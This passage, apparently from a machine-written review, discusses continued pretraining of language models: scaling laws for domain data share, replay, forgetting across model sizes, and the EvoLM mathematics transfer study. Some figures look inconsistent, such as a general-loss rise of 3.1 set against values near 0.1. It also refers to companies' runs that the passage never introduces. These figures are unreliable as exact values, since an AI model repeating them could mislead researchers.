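where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $r$ the domain share. The other symbols are fitted constants. For domain loss, the last term shrinks as more of the mixture comes from the right field. Its developers tested the law on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. As *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a developer can fit one curve for domain loss and one for general loss. The best share is then the one with the lowest domain loss among those that keep the rise in general loss below a chosen percentage.

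Later scaling laws account for more factors. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, include how much pretraining the base model has had. They adapted models trained on English and Arabic to French. Their law, fitted to models pretrained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, predicted the loss of a model pretrained on 279 more accurately than a law that ignored the amount of pretraining. Widely used small models are far outside that range. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, was pretrained on about 9 trillion tokens, or several thousand per parameter. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the loss throughout training for different shares of replay, while earlier laws predicted only the final loss.

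When text is scarce, a scaling law must also predict how many times to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) predicted 35 passes for a small set of Wikipedia text and 17 for academic papers, although it covers pretraining from scratch rather than continued pretraining. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) cautions that a data share chosen for one model size or training budget may not be the best for another.

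All of these laws optimise loss, so the critical share is the largest share of domain text that keeps general loss acceptable. That share may not give the best results on a new task. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test performance on tasks. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts the loss on any chosen field during pretraining, but also leaves direct prediction of task performance to future work.

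### Whether larger models forget less

At eBay, the 70B model lost less general ability than the 8B model, but it was also trained at a lower learning rate. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) covers a wider range of sizes, using open Pythia models trained on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. General loss rose by 3.1 in the 160M model and by 0.10 in the 12B model.

Every model received the same amount of Korean, so the larger ones had much less new text per parameter. In longer runs at a fixed learning rate, forgetting, measured as the rise in general loss, grew from 0.238 at 40 million tokens to 0.305 at 160 million in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the 12-billion-parameter model. A company that sees little forgetting after a short trial on a large model should therefore check again after the full run. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that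 forgetting depends on the amount of data, the learning rate and model capacity.

### A curve with task scores

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, came closer to measuring how transfer varies with the amount of domain text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, then continued pretraining it on 2 to 42 billion tokens of mathematical text plus 8 billion tokens of replay. They did a separate run, with a complete learning rate schedule, for each amount of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 mathematics questions and tested it on mathematics and four other kinds of problem: predicting what code does, logic, questions about tables and commonsense questions.

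Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 5% with 2 billion tokens of mathematical text to 12% with 32 billion, then levelled off. The average score on the other problems followed a similar trend, which is useful evidence of transfer because the fine-tuning covered only mathematics. But those problems include questions about tables that are also mathematical word problems, so the average partly reflects a skill close to the training text.

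Total training also grew from 10 to 50 billion tokens, and no comparison model continued training on general text for as long, so some of the improvement could come from longer training. The best amount of replay is uncertain. On school mathematics problems, models trained on 50 billion tokens scored 19.3% with no replay, 16.2% with 1.6 billion tokens of replay, 21.0% with 8 billion and 15.2% with 16 billion. This uneven pattern may reflect variation between runs. Qi and colleagues recommend a replay share of around 5%, but their best mixture had 16%.

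The study also compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, training both on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuning them in the same way. When both had first been pretrained on 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored 27.9% on the non-mathematics tests and the smaller one 23.8%. When both had been pretrained on 80 billion tokens, the smaller model scored slightly higher. The comparison did not include a 4-billion-parameter model without the mathematical text, so it cannot show which size gained more from continued pretraining.

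Loss curves cannot fill this gap. Among their fine-tuned models, Qi and colleagues found almost no correlation between perplexity and accuracy on the tasks.

The evidence lacks curves showing how performance on unseen tasks changes with the amount of training data, for several model families and sizes, with replay held fixed. Qi and colleagues used one family and public text. They fixed the amount of replay, so its share of the mixture fell from 80% to 16% as they added mathematics. Dialpad instead fixed the share in its runs on 1, 5 and 50 billion tokens. A longer run cannot keep both the amount and the share of replay constant, so each point on the curves also needs a control run of equal length on general text alone.
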